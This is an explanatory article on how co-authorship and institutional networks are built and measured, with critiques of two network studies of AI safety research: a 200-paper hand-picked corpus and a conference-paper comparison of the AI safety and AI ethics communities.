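# Co-authorship and institutional networks in AI safety research

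## How co-authorship networks are built and measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and harmless. Most researchers in the field work at universities, nonprofit research organisations, or frontier companies, which develop the most capable general AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). They often write papers together, and since papers list their authors and usually their authors' employers, they can be used to map who works with whom. In a co-authorship network, each point is an author, and a link joins any two authors who have written a paper together. In an institutional network, each point is an institution, and a link joins any two institutions whose staff have written a paper together.

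Several studies have mapped co-authorship in AI safety to find out whether a few companies, universities and nonprofits produce most of the field's research, and whether those same institutions connect its research groups. They may not be the same, because an institution can publish a great deal without ever co-authoring with outsiders, and a small nonprofit with a handful of papers can link groups that otherwise have no contact.

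The structure of a co-authorship network can suggest how independent a field's researchers are in their judgement. In *Scientific collaboration networks. II. Shortest paths, weighted networks, and centrality*, M. E. J. Newman (2001) traced the shortest chain of co-authors between two colleagues who both studied social networks, and found that it ran partly through papers on unrelated subjects. He thought this was probably a good sign, because it suggested that people had come to the field from different "camps" instead of all coming from one group or institution, and so were more likely to hold independent opinions. A concentrated AI safety field would raise the worry that its researchers' opinions are less independent, especially where they work for the companies whose models they assess.

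### From papers to a network

The work starts with choosing a corpus, the set of papers to analyse. An analyst can pick papers by hand, take the proceedings of certain conferences, or take whatever a database returns for a list of search terms. The analyst also chooses the span of years. In a companion paper, *Scientific collaboration networks. I. Network construction and fundamental results* (2001), Newman used only papers from 1995 to 1999, although some of his databases went back decades. He did this because older records were less complete, he wanted the same years for every field, and a long window merges several networks into one as people enter and leave a profession.

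The analyst then decides which names belong to the same person, and can mistakenly merge two people who share a name. Each person's affiliation usually comes from the address on the paper, so someone who moves from a university to a company is counted under the university on one paper and the company on the next. If an author gives two addresses on the same paper, the analyst must credit both institutions in full, divide the credit between them, or keep only one.

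A co-authorship network links every pair of authors who share a paper. A paper with n authors therefore yields n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 0 for a single author, 1 for two, 45 for ten and 499,500 for a thousand.

Four invented papers are enough to show how all the measures work. Lab L stands for a frontier company.

| Paper | Authors | Institutions | Links between authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Cal | Lab L | Ana–Ben, Ana–Cal, Ben–Cal |
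| 2 | Dee, Eli | University U | Dee–Eli |
| 3 | Eli, Fay | University U, Nonprofit N | Eli–Fay |
| 4 | Cal, Dee | Lab L, University U | Cal–Dee |

In the author network, Ana, Ben and Cal are all linked to each other, and a chain runs from Cal to Dee to Eli to Fay. The institutional network has only two links, L–U from paper 4 and U–N from paper 3. Papers 1 and 2 add no links to it because each was written within a single institution. If Lab L's staff wrote ten more papers among themselves, L would have by far the most papers in the example but still only one partner institution.

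All six authors belong to the giant component, the largest group in a network whose members are all connected, directly or through others. Newman found that it usually included 80 to 90 percent of the authors in a field. The share was lower in theoretical high-energy physics (71 percent) and computer science (57 percent), and he suspected that the databases were the reason. The computer science collection held preprints from only about 160 participating institutions. The size of the giant component depends partly on how the papers were collected. In the example, leaving out paper 4 splits the network into two halves of three authors each and leaves Lab L with no outside links. Building a corpus by following the co-authors of people already in it has the opposite effect, because it produces a well-connected network by construction.

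### Weighting the links

In a network with unweighted links, two people who wrote a short paper together count as no closer than any two of a thousand physicists on an experiment. When Newman ranked scientists by their average distance from everyone else in the network, experimentalists always came first because they work in large groups, though many pairs of authors in a very large collaboration have probably never met.

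His remedy was to give each pair of authors on an n-author paper a weight of 1/(n − 1), and to add up the weights over all the papers the two have written together:

w(A, B) = Σ 1/(n − 1), summed over the joint papers of A and B.

Newman weights each shared paper by 1/(n − 1), where n is its number of authors, on the assumption that an author divides time equally among the n − 1 co-authors. He called this a rough approximation, since people spend more time with some co-authors than with others. He considered giving more weight to names near the front of the author list but decided against it because some lists are alphabetical. In his example, two authors share three papers, which have four, two and three authors, so their link has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6.

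In the four-paper example, each link from paper 1 weighs 1/2 and each of the other three links weighs 1. The weights of an author's links add up to the number of papers that author has written with others, which is 1 for Ana, Ben and Fay and 2 for Cal, Dee and Eli. This is true in any network weighted this way, and it makes the scheme attractive because a long author list alone doesn't raise anyone's total. When Newman repeated his ranking with weighted links (taking the distance between two co-authors as 1 divided by their weight), experimentalists no longer dominated it. The fifth best connected of some 8,000 high-energy theorists had only three collaborators.

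*What holds AI safety together?*, a network study by social science doctoral students that covers 200 papers, describes its method as Newman's weighting but gives the weight as 1/√(n − 1) instead of 1/(n − 1). An author's links from one paper therefore add up to √(n − 1) instead of 1, which is 3 for a ten-author paper and 10 for a paper with 101 authors. Large papers still count for more than small ones, though much less than they would without weighting.

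### Counting papers

The same problem arises when an analyst credits institutions with papers. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) describes the two usual rules. Full counting credits each co-author with a whole paper, while fractional counting credits each of N co-authors with 1/N of it, so that every paper has a total weight of one. Full counting likewise credits each institution with a whole paper, and fractional counting divides the paper among the institutions, usually in proportion to their shares of the authors.

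In the example, the full counts are L 2, U 3 and N 1. They add up to six, although there are only four papers, because papers 3 and 4 each count twice. The fractional counts are L 1.5 (all of paper 1 and half of paper 4), U 2 and N 0.5, which add up to four. Both methods give the same ranking, but L's count goes from twice N's to three times N's because N's only paper is shared.

The gap between full and fractional counting can become large when papers have many authors. Suppose nine company researchers and one professor write a paper. Full counting gives the company and the university one paper each, while fractional counting gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A university whose staff often join company projects in ones and twos will therefore look like a major producer under full counting and a minor one under fractional counting. Full counting measures how many papers an institution had a part in.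 Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work it did, but relies on the doubtful assumption that all authors did the same amount.

Perianes-Rodriguez and his colleagues applied the distinction between full and fractional counting to co-authorship links. Under full counting, a researcher who writes a paper with 500 others gets 100 times the total link weight of one who writes a paper with five others. Their fractional method gives both researchers the same total by weighting each link 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. They point out that this is equivalent to Newman's scheme.

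Leydesdorff and Park (2016) replied in *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* that fractional counting is a good idea but that this version of it can go wrong for institutions. An institution, unlike an author, can appear on a paper several times, through several members of staff. If a paper with n authors has a authors from institution A and b from institution B, the link between the institutions gets a weight of ab/(n − 1). The weighting was supposed to stop large papers from counting for more, but a paper with one author from each institution gives the link a weight of 1, while a ten-author paper with five from each gives it 25/9, or about 2.8.

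Leydesdorff and Park offer two other denominators. Dividing by n² gives 0.25 for both papers but counts each author as their own collaborator. Dividing by n(n − 1)/2, their default, gives 1 for the small paper and 0.56 for the large one. No denominator has become standard, so the strength of a tie between, say, a company and a university depends on a formula that readers of a network diagram rarely see.

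### Who is central

Betweenness centrality measures how often a point lies on the shortest paths between other points. For an author v it is

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t), summed over all pairs of other authors s and t,

where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. Cal scores 6, because Ana and Ben can each reach Dee, Eli and Fay only through Cal. Dee also scores 6, standing between three authors on one side and two on the other. Eli, who is Fay's only contact, scores 4. Ana, Ben and Fay score 0. To compare networks of different sizes, analysts divide by the number of pairs of other authors, here 10, which gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4.

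Newman counts a path's two endpoints as part of the path. If each pair is counted once, this would add 5 to every score here without changing the ranking. His published algorithm contained an error, which *Comment on "Scientific collaboration networks. II"* (2005) reported along with a corrected version that runs about as fast.

He interpreted high betweenness as a sign that an author controls the flow of information, which assumes that information travels by the shortest path and that every pair of authors has equally much to pass on. In Newman's networks of physicists and other scientists, the person with the highest betweenness was well ahead of the second, who was well ahead of the third. In the Los Alamos archive of physics preprints, an average of 64 percent of an author's shortest paths to other scientists ran through a single collaborator. A small number of bridging authors, people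 whose papers link groups with few other links between them, is therefore roughly what one should expect in any research field, so finding them in AI safety would not by itself show that the field is unusual.

Eigenvector centrality rewards having well-connected neighbours. An author's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of the authors linked to him or her:

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all other authors j,

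where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j (1 or 0 in an unweighted network) and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. In practice a computer starts everyone at the same score, replaces each score with the weighted sum of the neighbours' scores, rescales, and repeats until the numbers settle. The table gives the results for the example, with the highest score set to 1.

| Author | Links | Sum of Newman weights | Betweenness | Eigenvector, unweighted | Eigenvector, Newman weights |
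|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Cal | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Dee | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Eli | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Fay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Ana and Ben have written one paper each and don't link any other authors to each other, yet without weights they score well above Dee on eigenvector centrality. This is because they form a triangle with Cal, and each member's score raises the other two. Newman's weights nearly reverse the order, putting Dee first and Ana and Ben last. This effect comes from a single three-author paper, and it would be far stronger with a fifty-author paper, so an eigenvector ranking of authors means little unless the reader knows how the analyst weighted the links.

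The unweighted scores for institutions are 1 for U and 0.71 for both L and N. L has written more papers than N by any counting method, but papers without outside authors don't add to these scores, so a company can lead in output and still rank low in centrality.

### Whether like links with like

Homophily is the tendency of links to join authors or institutions of the same kind. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures it as the fraction of links, or of link weight, that falls within a category. If employers are the categories, four of the six links in the example, or 67 percent, join authors at the same institution. With Newman's weights, the fraction is 2.5 out of 4.5, or 56 percent, because each link inside Lab L counts as half.

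Whether 67 percent is a high share of internal links depends on how the authors are divided among employers. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six authors, 4 share an employer, so randomly reassigning the affiliations would make 27 percent of links internal on average. Researchers make this comparison with a null model, a randomised version of the network.

The assortativity coefficient builds a comparison into the formula:

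r = (S − E) / (1 − E),

where S is the share of links within a category and E is the share one would expect if links formed at random while everyone kept the same number of them. A value of 1 means that all links stay within categories, and 0 means that they do so no more than chance would produce. Six links have twelve ends, of which the authors at L hold 7, those at U hold 4 and Fay at N holds 1. So E = (7/12)² + (4/12)² + (1/12)² = 0.458, and r is about 0.38.

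Assortativity is very different in the institutional network, even though the papers are the same. The only links are L–U and U–N, which both join institutions of different types, so S is 0, E is 0.375 and r is −0.6. The result differs only because papers written inside one institution drop out. Assortativity among institutions can therefore be low even when researchers mostly write with their own colleagues.

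Network scientists also use "assortativity" to mean degree assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of co-authors that linked authors have. It is positive when authors with many co-authors tend to work with each other. According to *Convexity in scientific collaboration networks* (2018), Newman found it positive in every scientific field he examined. An assortativity coefficient reported without its formula could be either kind.

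### How concentrated the field is

Concentration is the degree to which a few institutions or authors account for most papers, citations or links. Let xᵢ be the number of papers of institution i, sᵢ its share of the total, m the number of institutions and x̄ the average number of papers per institution.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. It is easy to understand, and it ignores everything below rank k.

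The Herfindahl index is H = Σ sᵢ², where sᵢ is institution i's share of the total. It ranges from 1/m, when all m institutions have equal shares, to 1, when one institution has the entire total. Squaring gives larger shares disproportionate weight.

The Gini coefficient is G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2m²x̄), which is half the average difference in size between two institutions, divided by the average size of all m institutions. It is 0 when all institutions are the same size and approaches 1 when one institution out of many has everything.

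| Counting | L | U | N | Top-1 share | Top-2 share | Herfindahl | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 83% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Fractional | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Fractional counting makes this field look slightly more concentrated, because the smallest institution loses half its credit. The choice of corpus can matter more. Suppose a wider search turns up three more institutions with one paper each. Under full counting, the top share falls from 50 to 33 percent and the Herfindahl index from 0.39 to 0.21, so the field looks less concentrated. But the Gini coefficient rises from 0.22 to 0.24, because it measures inequality among the institutions in the corpus, and there are now more small ones to compare with U. Two analysts could therefore make correct calculations from the same enlarged corpus and disagree about whether concentration had risen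 or fallen.

Connections between communities can also be concentrated in a few authors. Roytburg and Miller measure this with bridge concentration, the share of shortest paths between two communities that pass through a chosen number of top authors. In the example, every path between the lab and the nonprofit goes through both Dee and Eli, so either of them alone accounts for 100 percent of the shortest paths.

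### What a link records and what it misses

*Co-authorship network analysis in health research* describes co-authorship as an official statement that two or more authors or organisations took part in a piece of work, and notes that its meaning is still debated. Newman, in *The structure of scientific collaboration networks*, defended it as a fairly strict test of acquaintance. Most co-authors know one another quite well, but the test misses many scientists who know one another and have never written a paper together. He saw no harm in this strictness as long as the test is applied consistently.

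Co-authorship is an inconsistent measure of contact between researchers because authorship customs differ. Colleagues suggested to Newman that some biomedical researchers had enormous numbers of collaborators because laboratory directors in that field sign every paper their laboratory produces. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman mentions researchers who become co-authors in return for synthesising the reagents for an experiment. If companies and universities in AI safety also follow different customs, links to company authors and links to university authors represent different amounts of contact, and no weighting formula can correct for the difference.

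Much collaboration leaves no link in a co-authorship network. Newman's second 2001 paper adds none because he was its only author. Yet in the acknowledgements he thanks the mathematician Steve Strogatz for suggesting one of the calculations and the keepers of four databases for the data, and he lists the National Science Foundation and Intel Corporation as funders. Co-authorship networks also don't show who provided compute, the processing power that AI experiments use. Even if Lab L had paid for every experiment in paper 2, the paper would still appear as the work of University U alone.

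Co-authorship networks also miss influence through reading. Citations would capture some of it, but Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship because citations are noisy, run in one direction, and are an imperfect signal of intellectual reception, whereas writing a paper together is direct collaboration. They accept that their results therefore measure social and institutional separation and may miss ideas that spread between groups through published work. Even if Fay took the whole idea for paper 3 from reading paper 1, the network would still place Fay four links away from Ana.

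## A network of 200 hand-picked AI safety papers

In *What holds AI safety together?*, Anna Thieser and a fellow social science PhD student at Columbia University used co-authorship to work out which people and institutions connect the field. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and drew one network of authors and another of institutions. They posted the results on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, and asked readers to point out missing papers and other mistakes.

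In this corpus Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers, but elite universities are more central in the institutional network. The students conclude that the companies are insular, and that a small group of researchers who have worked in several places connects the field. Their evidence about the companies is indirect but fairly persuasive. The conclusion about the researchers has weaker support than it appears to, because the students seem to have compared this group mainly with people who had written only one paper.

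### How the students chose the papers

The students wanted a corpus that reflected what practitioners see as the canon. They started with landmark papers and added others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a related site for more technical work), and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the result against four reading lists: LessWrong's "Best Of" page on AI safety, the materials recommended by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the syllabus of Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, and the references in Dan Hendrycks' textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

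They had considered using numerical criteria instead, but worried that keywords would distort the picture of a fragmented field whose members come from many disciplines. The worry is reasonable, since a paper can be important to AI safety without using the word "safety". Choosing papers by hand limited the corpus to 200, whereas Roytburg and Miller, who worked from conference proceedings and included AI ethics, had 6,442.

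Choosing papers by hand also affects who looks central. An analyst who looks up a well-known researcher and adds several of their papers makes that researcher a repeat author, and only repeat authors can connect one paper to another. The students report that academics are overrepresented among the authors with the highest betweenness centrality, and suggest that a handful of "superstar researchers" have an outsize influence on collaboration. That may be true, but a search that begins with prominent people would tend to produce the same result either way.

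The same goes for the finding that over 95 percent of the authors belong to a single giant component. Newman usually found 80 to 90 percent in other sciences, and the students take their higher figure as evidence of a densely connected community. But a giant component can be sparse. A paper joins it if just one of its authors also wrote another paper in it, and with at least nine authors on average, each paper has many chances to join. No more than about 90 authors are outside the component, roughly the number that ten average papers would have. Since the students found some of the papers by looking up people who had written others, a figure this high is not surprising.

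### Authors with several affiliations

*What holds AI safety together?* finds that authors whose affiliation changes from one paper to another make up less than 10 percent of the population but over 60 percent of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. The students say that these authors are overrepresented at any threshold. Most changed jobs in mid-career, and only a minority were graduate students who moved to a company or nonprofit after publishing their first papers at a university.

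These two percentages can't both be right if a quarter of the authors are above the 75th percentile. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454 authors, and 60 percent of those would be 272, but 10 percent of 1,815 is only 181. The likeliest explanation is that most authors have a betweenness of exactly zero. The 75th percentile is then also zero, and the authors above it are simply those with any betweenness at all. For the figures to fit together, there can be only about 300 such authors, which leaves at least 83 percent on zero. (The students may instead have meant that over 60 percent of the authors with several affiliations are above the threshold, which would be a different claim.)

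It makes sense that so many authors in a corpus like this have a betweenness of zero. If an author has only one paper in the corpus, her co-authors are all directly linked to each other, so no shortest path between two other people has to pass through her. Her betweenness is therefore zero however many co-authors she has. Weighting the links doesn't change this, as long as a heavier link counts as a shorter distance.

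An author also needs at least two papers to have different affiliations across them. The authors with several affiliations are therefore all repeat authors, while most authors in the whole population probably have only one paper, and an author with one paper must have zero betweenness.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 295 of the 1,815 authors have written more than one paper, that these 295 are the only ones with any betweenness, and that 180 of them have changed affiliation. Then 9.9 percent of all authors and 61 percent of those with any betweenness have several affiliations, as the students report. Yet among the repeat authors, changing affiliation has nothing to do with having betweenness, because those who stayed where they were have some too.

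Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem. Authors with more papers tend to have higher betweenness, and they also have more chances to list a new affiliation. If an author has a 20 percent chance of changing affiliation between one paper and the next, the chance of at least one change is 20 percent for someone with two papers and 67 percent for someone with six. We would therefore expect more movers towards the top of the ranking even if moving had no effect on anyone's position.

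A fair test would compare movers with non-movers who wrote the same number of papers over a similar span of years. The students could also build a null model by shuffling the label "several affiliations" among authors with equal numbers of papers, then count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap in betweenness at least as large as the real one.

Movers might well pass this test. Someone who writes papers at a university, joins a company and then writes with new colleagues there will connect two groups that may have no other contact. But this connection may not appear in the institutional network. In the four-paper example from the previous section, suppose Dee had moved from University U to Lab L before writing paper 4 with Cal. The author network would look the same, and Dee would still tie with Cal for the highest betweenness. But the institutional network would lose its link between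 L and U, because Dee and Cal would both list Lab L as their address on paper 4. A company that hires many academics can therefore look cut off from universities even when its staff have written papers with people who still work at them.

The students' choice to weight by 1/√(n − 1) instead of Newman's 1/(n − 1) may also affect which repeat authors rank highest, because the relative difference between the two weights grows quickly with the number of authors.

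| Authors on the paper | Links | Total weight, Newman | Total weight, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 25 | 175 |

With the students' formula, a 50-author paper has as much total weight in the network as 175 two-author papers, compared with 25 under Newman's. If the students also defined distance as 1 divided by the weight, as Newman did, a link from a 50-author paper is 7 times as long as one from a two-author paper, instead of 49 times. More of the shortest paths would then run through very large collaborations, and people who co-wrote one of these papers and a few others would gain the most.

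### Whether the companies are insular

The institutional network also has a giant component, which contains 347 of the 363 institutions (95.6 percent). Elite universities hold most of the top places by eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions whose partners also score highly. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers but rank much lower, and the students take this to mean that the companies' research is more insular than that of universities and nonprofits.

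This ranking depends on how the students weighted the links between institutions. They assume that a collaboration is stronger if it involves more points of contact, so when a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, they give the link a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). In their example of a ten-author paper, a five-five split gives a weight of ln 26, or 3.26, and a nine-one split gives ln 10, or 2.30. The even split therefore makes the link about 1.4 times as strong. Without the logarithm, it would be about 2.6 times as strong (26 against 10), so the formula somewhat limits the weight given to large teams.

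However, it doesn't limit the influence of papers with many institutions. Suppose 20 universities each contribute one author to a survey of the field. Every pair of universities gets a link with a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, so each university's 19 links add up to about 13.2. A company that writes a paper with one university, with five authors on each side, gets 3.26, so it would need about four such papers to match what each of the 20 universities gained from one survey. The effect on eigenvector centrality can be even larger, because the 20 universities also raise one another's scores. With 363 institutions spread over only 200 papers, some papers probably have long lists of institutions, and a few of them could have a large influence on the ranking.

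Even with perfect weights, an institution with many partners can have a low eigenvector score. Suppose four universities have all written papers with each other, and a company has written papers with one of them and with three small nonprofits that have no other partners. All the links have the same weight. The company has four partners, as many as the best-connected university and one more than each of the other universities. Yet if the best-connected university has a score of 1, the other three each score 0.89 and the company scores only 0.46, because most of its partners are poorly connected.

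A simpler measure would be the share of each institution's papers that have at least one outside author. The students already have the data to calculate this share, which would show directly whether company researchers write with outsiders less often than academics do.

My guess would be... 

that they do. The companies have the most papers and therefore the most opportunities to form links. If they wrote with outsiders as often as universities do, one would expect to find them near the top of the ranking, not far below it.

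### The "trading zone"

The students think AI safety looks more like a "trading zone" than a unified field. By this they mean a place where institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, compute and legitimacy without encroaching on each other's autonomy. In the network, institutions of the same type form dense clusters, which are connected by ties between types. The students argue that neither a fully unified field nor a set of separate but overlapping communities would have this structure.

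Their main statistic for the institutional network is an assortativity coefficient of 0.087. They don't give the formula, but their argument holds only if the coefficient compares types of institution, such as universities, companies and nonprofits. On that reading, 0.087 means that institutions of the same type are linked only slightly more often than chance would produce. For example, if universities accounted for half of all link ends, and companies and nonprofits for a quarter each, 37.5 percent of links would join institutions of the same type by chance. With a coefficient of 0.087, the share would be 43 percent.

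A difference of about five percentage points is weak evidence of dense clusters of the same type. A coefficient near zero would also be expected in a unified field, where researchers chose co-authors regardless of their type of institution, so if anything the figure supports the view that the students reject.

They also say it supports their intuition that collaboration between institutions holds AI safety together. But every link in an institutional network joins two different institutions, whatever the coefficient. The coefficient can only show whether those links connect different types of institution.

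The clusters may still exist in the author network, where academic and company authors appear in separate areas of the diagram. The coefficient for authors could be high even though the institutional one is close to zero, as in the four-paper example. Calculating the author coefficient would test the trading-zone idea better, though it still wouldn't show whether institutions trade money, compute or legitimacy.

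Other support for the idea comes from a talk by Thieser and the sociologist Gil Eyal. According to its announcement in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), they described AI safety as a trading zone, based on 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours, a career platform. They found that employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with industry innovation, and independent thought with teamwork. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology conference paper from August 2026 with nearly the same title as the talk, adds a collaboration network and an analysis of safety experiments to the evidence from job advertisements. It argues that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and for-profit worlds.

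The job postings are useful because they don't depend on which papers the students chose. They show that employers want people who can work across sectors, but not that such people connect the field once hired. Showing that still requires the comparison between movers and other repeat authors.

### Fellowship programmes

The first commenter on the post suggested a different explanation for the universities' high centrality. They thought a lot of AI safety research comes from nonprofit fellowship programmes whose mentors come from other institutions. The best known is probably MATS, which pairs newer researchers with experienced ones for a research project. The commenter estimated that MATS had produced about 185 papers, nearly as many as in the whole corpus, and suggested that the students also check papers from EleutherAI, Apart, PIBBSS, Pivotal, SPAR, ERA, LASR and MARS.

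A fellowship can bring together people who would otherwise have had no reason to work together, but the resulting links between institutions depend on which affiliations they list on the paper. For example, two fellows might be PhD students at Universities V and W, with a mentor from Lab L.

| Addresses on the paper | Links between institutions |
|---|---|
| Fellows give their universities, mentor gives Lab L | V–W, V–L, W–L |
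| Fellows give the programme, mentor gives Lab L | Programme–L |
| Fellows give both their university and the programme, mentor gives Lab L | All six pairs among V, W, L and the programme |
| All three give only the programme | None |

The research is the same in every row. The first row omits the programme that arranged the collaboration, and links two universities that may have known nothing about it to each other and to a frontier company. If many fellows list their affiliations this way, universities will seem to be bringing the field's researchers together when fellowships are arranging many of the collaborations.

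A corpus that leaves out most fellowship papers will also make the companies look more insular than they are, because company researchers who mentor fellows write papers with outsiders. The effect could be large for a company with many mentors.

The result on authors with several affiliations could also change. A fellow who lists a university on one paper and the programme on the next has several affiliations without having changed careers. The same is true of a mentor who lists the programme on some papers.

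The students agreed that university centrality might be an artefact of how fellows and mentors give their affiliations, and said they would check how common this was. They also promised to look for a way to show how many of the authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other connections to fellowships. This would help to settle who the bridging authors are. It might even strengthen the trading-zone idea, since a programme that brings together students, academics and company researchers is a much more literal trading zone than a university department.

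### Larger corpora and comparison fields

The same reader estimated that adding every paper from the fellowship programmes and similar organisations would bring the corpus to between 400 and 500 papers. The reader suggested then collecting papers from the websites of all the organisations in two AI safety directories. Another reader, whom the students call Owain, advised them to be much less selective about topic and quality and see how much the results changed. The students agreed this would be an important check and said they planned to do it eventually.

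A larger corpus would not necessarily be more representative. If the students doubled their 200 papers by adding only those from the organisations on the first reader's list, half of the new corpus would come from these organisations, and the network would almost inevitably have many links between fellows and mentors. Running the analysis with and without the added papers would be more informative. If universities stayed at the top and companies well below them in both versions, the fellowships could not be the main explanation.

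josh l, another commenter, called 200 papers "a narrow base" and wanted the students to state plainly that they had selected papers that certain people treat as canon. He or she proposed adding a network of citations, and pointed out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers in the corpus, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Even after strict filtering for relevance, these would make up a far larger population than the canon.

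The students replied that every hand-picked sample is opinionated, which was why they had asked for feedback. They had considered citations, but said that older papers have had more time to collect them, and that this is hard to correct for convincingly in a field that moves quickly and publishes much of its work as posts and preprints. Like Roytburg and Miller, they found citations harder to interpret than co-authorship. These are good reasons to use co-authorship to study collaboration, but they don't address the complaint about the canon, because the students could take a wider set of papers from a citation search and still draw only the co-authorship links.

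One reader noticed that Anthropic was close to Oxford on the diagram and DeepMind close to Berkeley, while OpenAI stood apart, and wondered whether this reflected the companies' intellectual origins. The students thought the question was worth investigating. Distance on a network diagram is weak evidence of this, because drawing software has to fit hundreds of points onto a flat page and can place two institutions side by side when they have few or no links. The weights of the links would be better evidence.

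That reader also asked for a similar map of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. The students had been considering a comparison with another area of computer science, or with another technology with strong ties to industry, such as blockchain mechanism design. They thought capabilities research would make a richer story but a weaker outside check on whether AI safety is unusual. It would still be a good test of their claim about the companies. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are just as insular when they publish on capabilities, their low rank in the safety network probably reflects how they publish in general.

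## A network of conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics

In a study posted in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller asked whether AI safety and AI ethics are separate research communities. They collected papers from conference proceedings instead of picking them by hand. They use "safety" to mean work on robustness, alignment, control and long-term risk, and "ethics" to mean work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the harms AI already causes.

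They concluded that the two fields are insular and that a few people connect them. In their network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field, and the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. The fields are somewhat separate, but less so than these numbers suggest. Half of the authors in the network use keywords from both fields in their papers, and most of the concentration would exist regardless of which field each author worked in.

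Roytburg and Miller published the study again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The results are the same in both versions. The proceedings version links to the code and data but lacks the appendices, which contain the keyword lists, the checks on the filter and some of the figures most important to the discussion below.

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

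The twelve venues are four general conferences on machine learning and AI, five on natural language processing, and three that specialise in ethics or safety. Roytburg and Miller collected every paper from these venues from 2020 to 2025, except those from the 2025 editions of ICML and NeurIPS, which weren't yet available. They then searched the papers for 216 keywords drawn from surveys of the two fields. The 114 safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", but also "interpretability", "out-of-distribution" and "testing". The 102 ethics keywords include "algorithmic bias", "hate speech" and "copyright".

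The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the title and abstract of every paper with at least one match to determine whether the paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics.

| Venue | All papers | After keyword search | After language model | Share of all papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five language venues (ACL Anthology) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
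| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 5.5% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| FAccT (ethics) | 890 | 843 | 814 | 91.5% |
| AIES (ethics) | 583 | 560 | 535 | 91.8% |
| SaTML (secure and trustworthy machine learning) | 130 | 115 | 112 | 86.2% |
| Total | 102,329 | 11,746 | 6,442 | 6.3% |

(Roytburg and Miller print 11,831 as the total after the keyword search, but the column adds up to 11,746.)

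The researchers tested the keywords on 225 papers whose field they already knew: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated ones from NeurIPS. The keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, with false positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. These false positive rates are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. If they were measured only on the unrelated papers, more than half of ordinary NeurIPS papers should match a keyword, but only 13 percent of all NeurIPS papers did. If they were also measured on papers from the other field, a large share of safety papers should match ethics keywords, but only 9.5 percent of the final corpus has keywords of both kinds. Perhaps the researchers searched more of each paper's text in the test than in the real search.

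The language model did better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and each agreed with it on about nine in ten. They agreed with each other on 111, which Roytburg and Miller report as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But 0.925 is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so the real kappa must be lower. The filter still seems good at removing irrelevant papers, but it can't recover relevant ones that the keywords missed.

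Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because finding the relevant ones would have meant following networks of authors, which would distort a study of networks. This is a good reason, as the 200-paper corpus shows. But their corpus therefore lacks technical reports and influential preprints, in which frontier companies may publish much of their safety research. It also counts as "safety" a good deal of work on explainability and unfamiliar data whose authors may not think of themselves as AI safety researchers. Its safety community is therefore a different population from the students' canon.

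The 6,442 papers have 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller dropped the 16,126 who had only one paper in the corpus, because their number in each field would otherwise drive the results. This sensibly avoids the problem in *What holds AI safety together?*, where authors with several affiliations may look like bridges only because most other authors have a single paper. The remaining 4,564 authors make up the network. Their names came from two databases, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, so any mistakes those databases made in identifying authors carry over into the network.

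### The safety, ethics and mixed labels

Each paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords from both lists. A paper with a score of 1 is a pure safety paper, and one with a score of 0 is a pure ethics paper. Any score in between makes a paper mixed, such as the 0.75 for a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword. Authors get their labels in the same way, from all of their papers together.

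| | Total | Safety only | Mixed | Ethics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442 | 2,874 (44.6%) | 609 (9.5%) | 2,959 (45.9%) |
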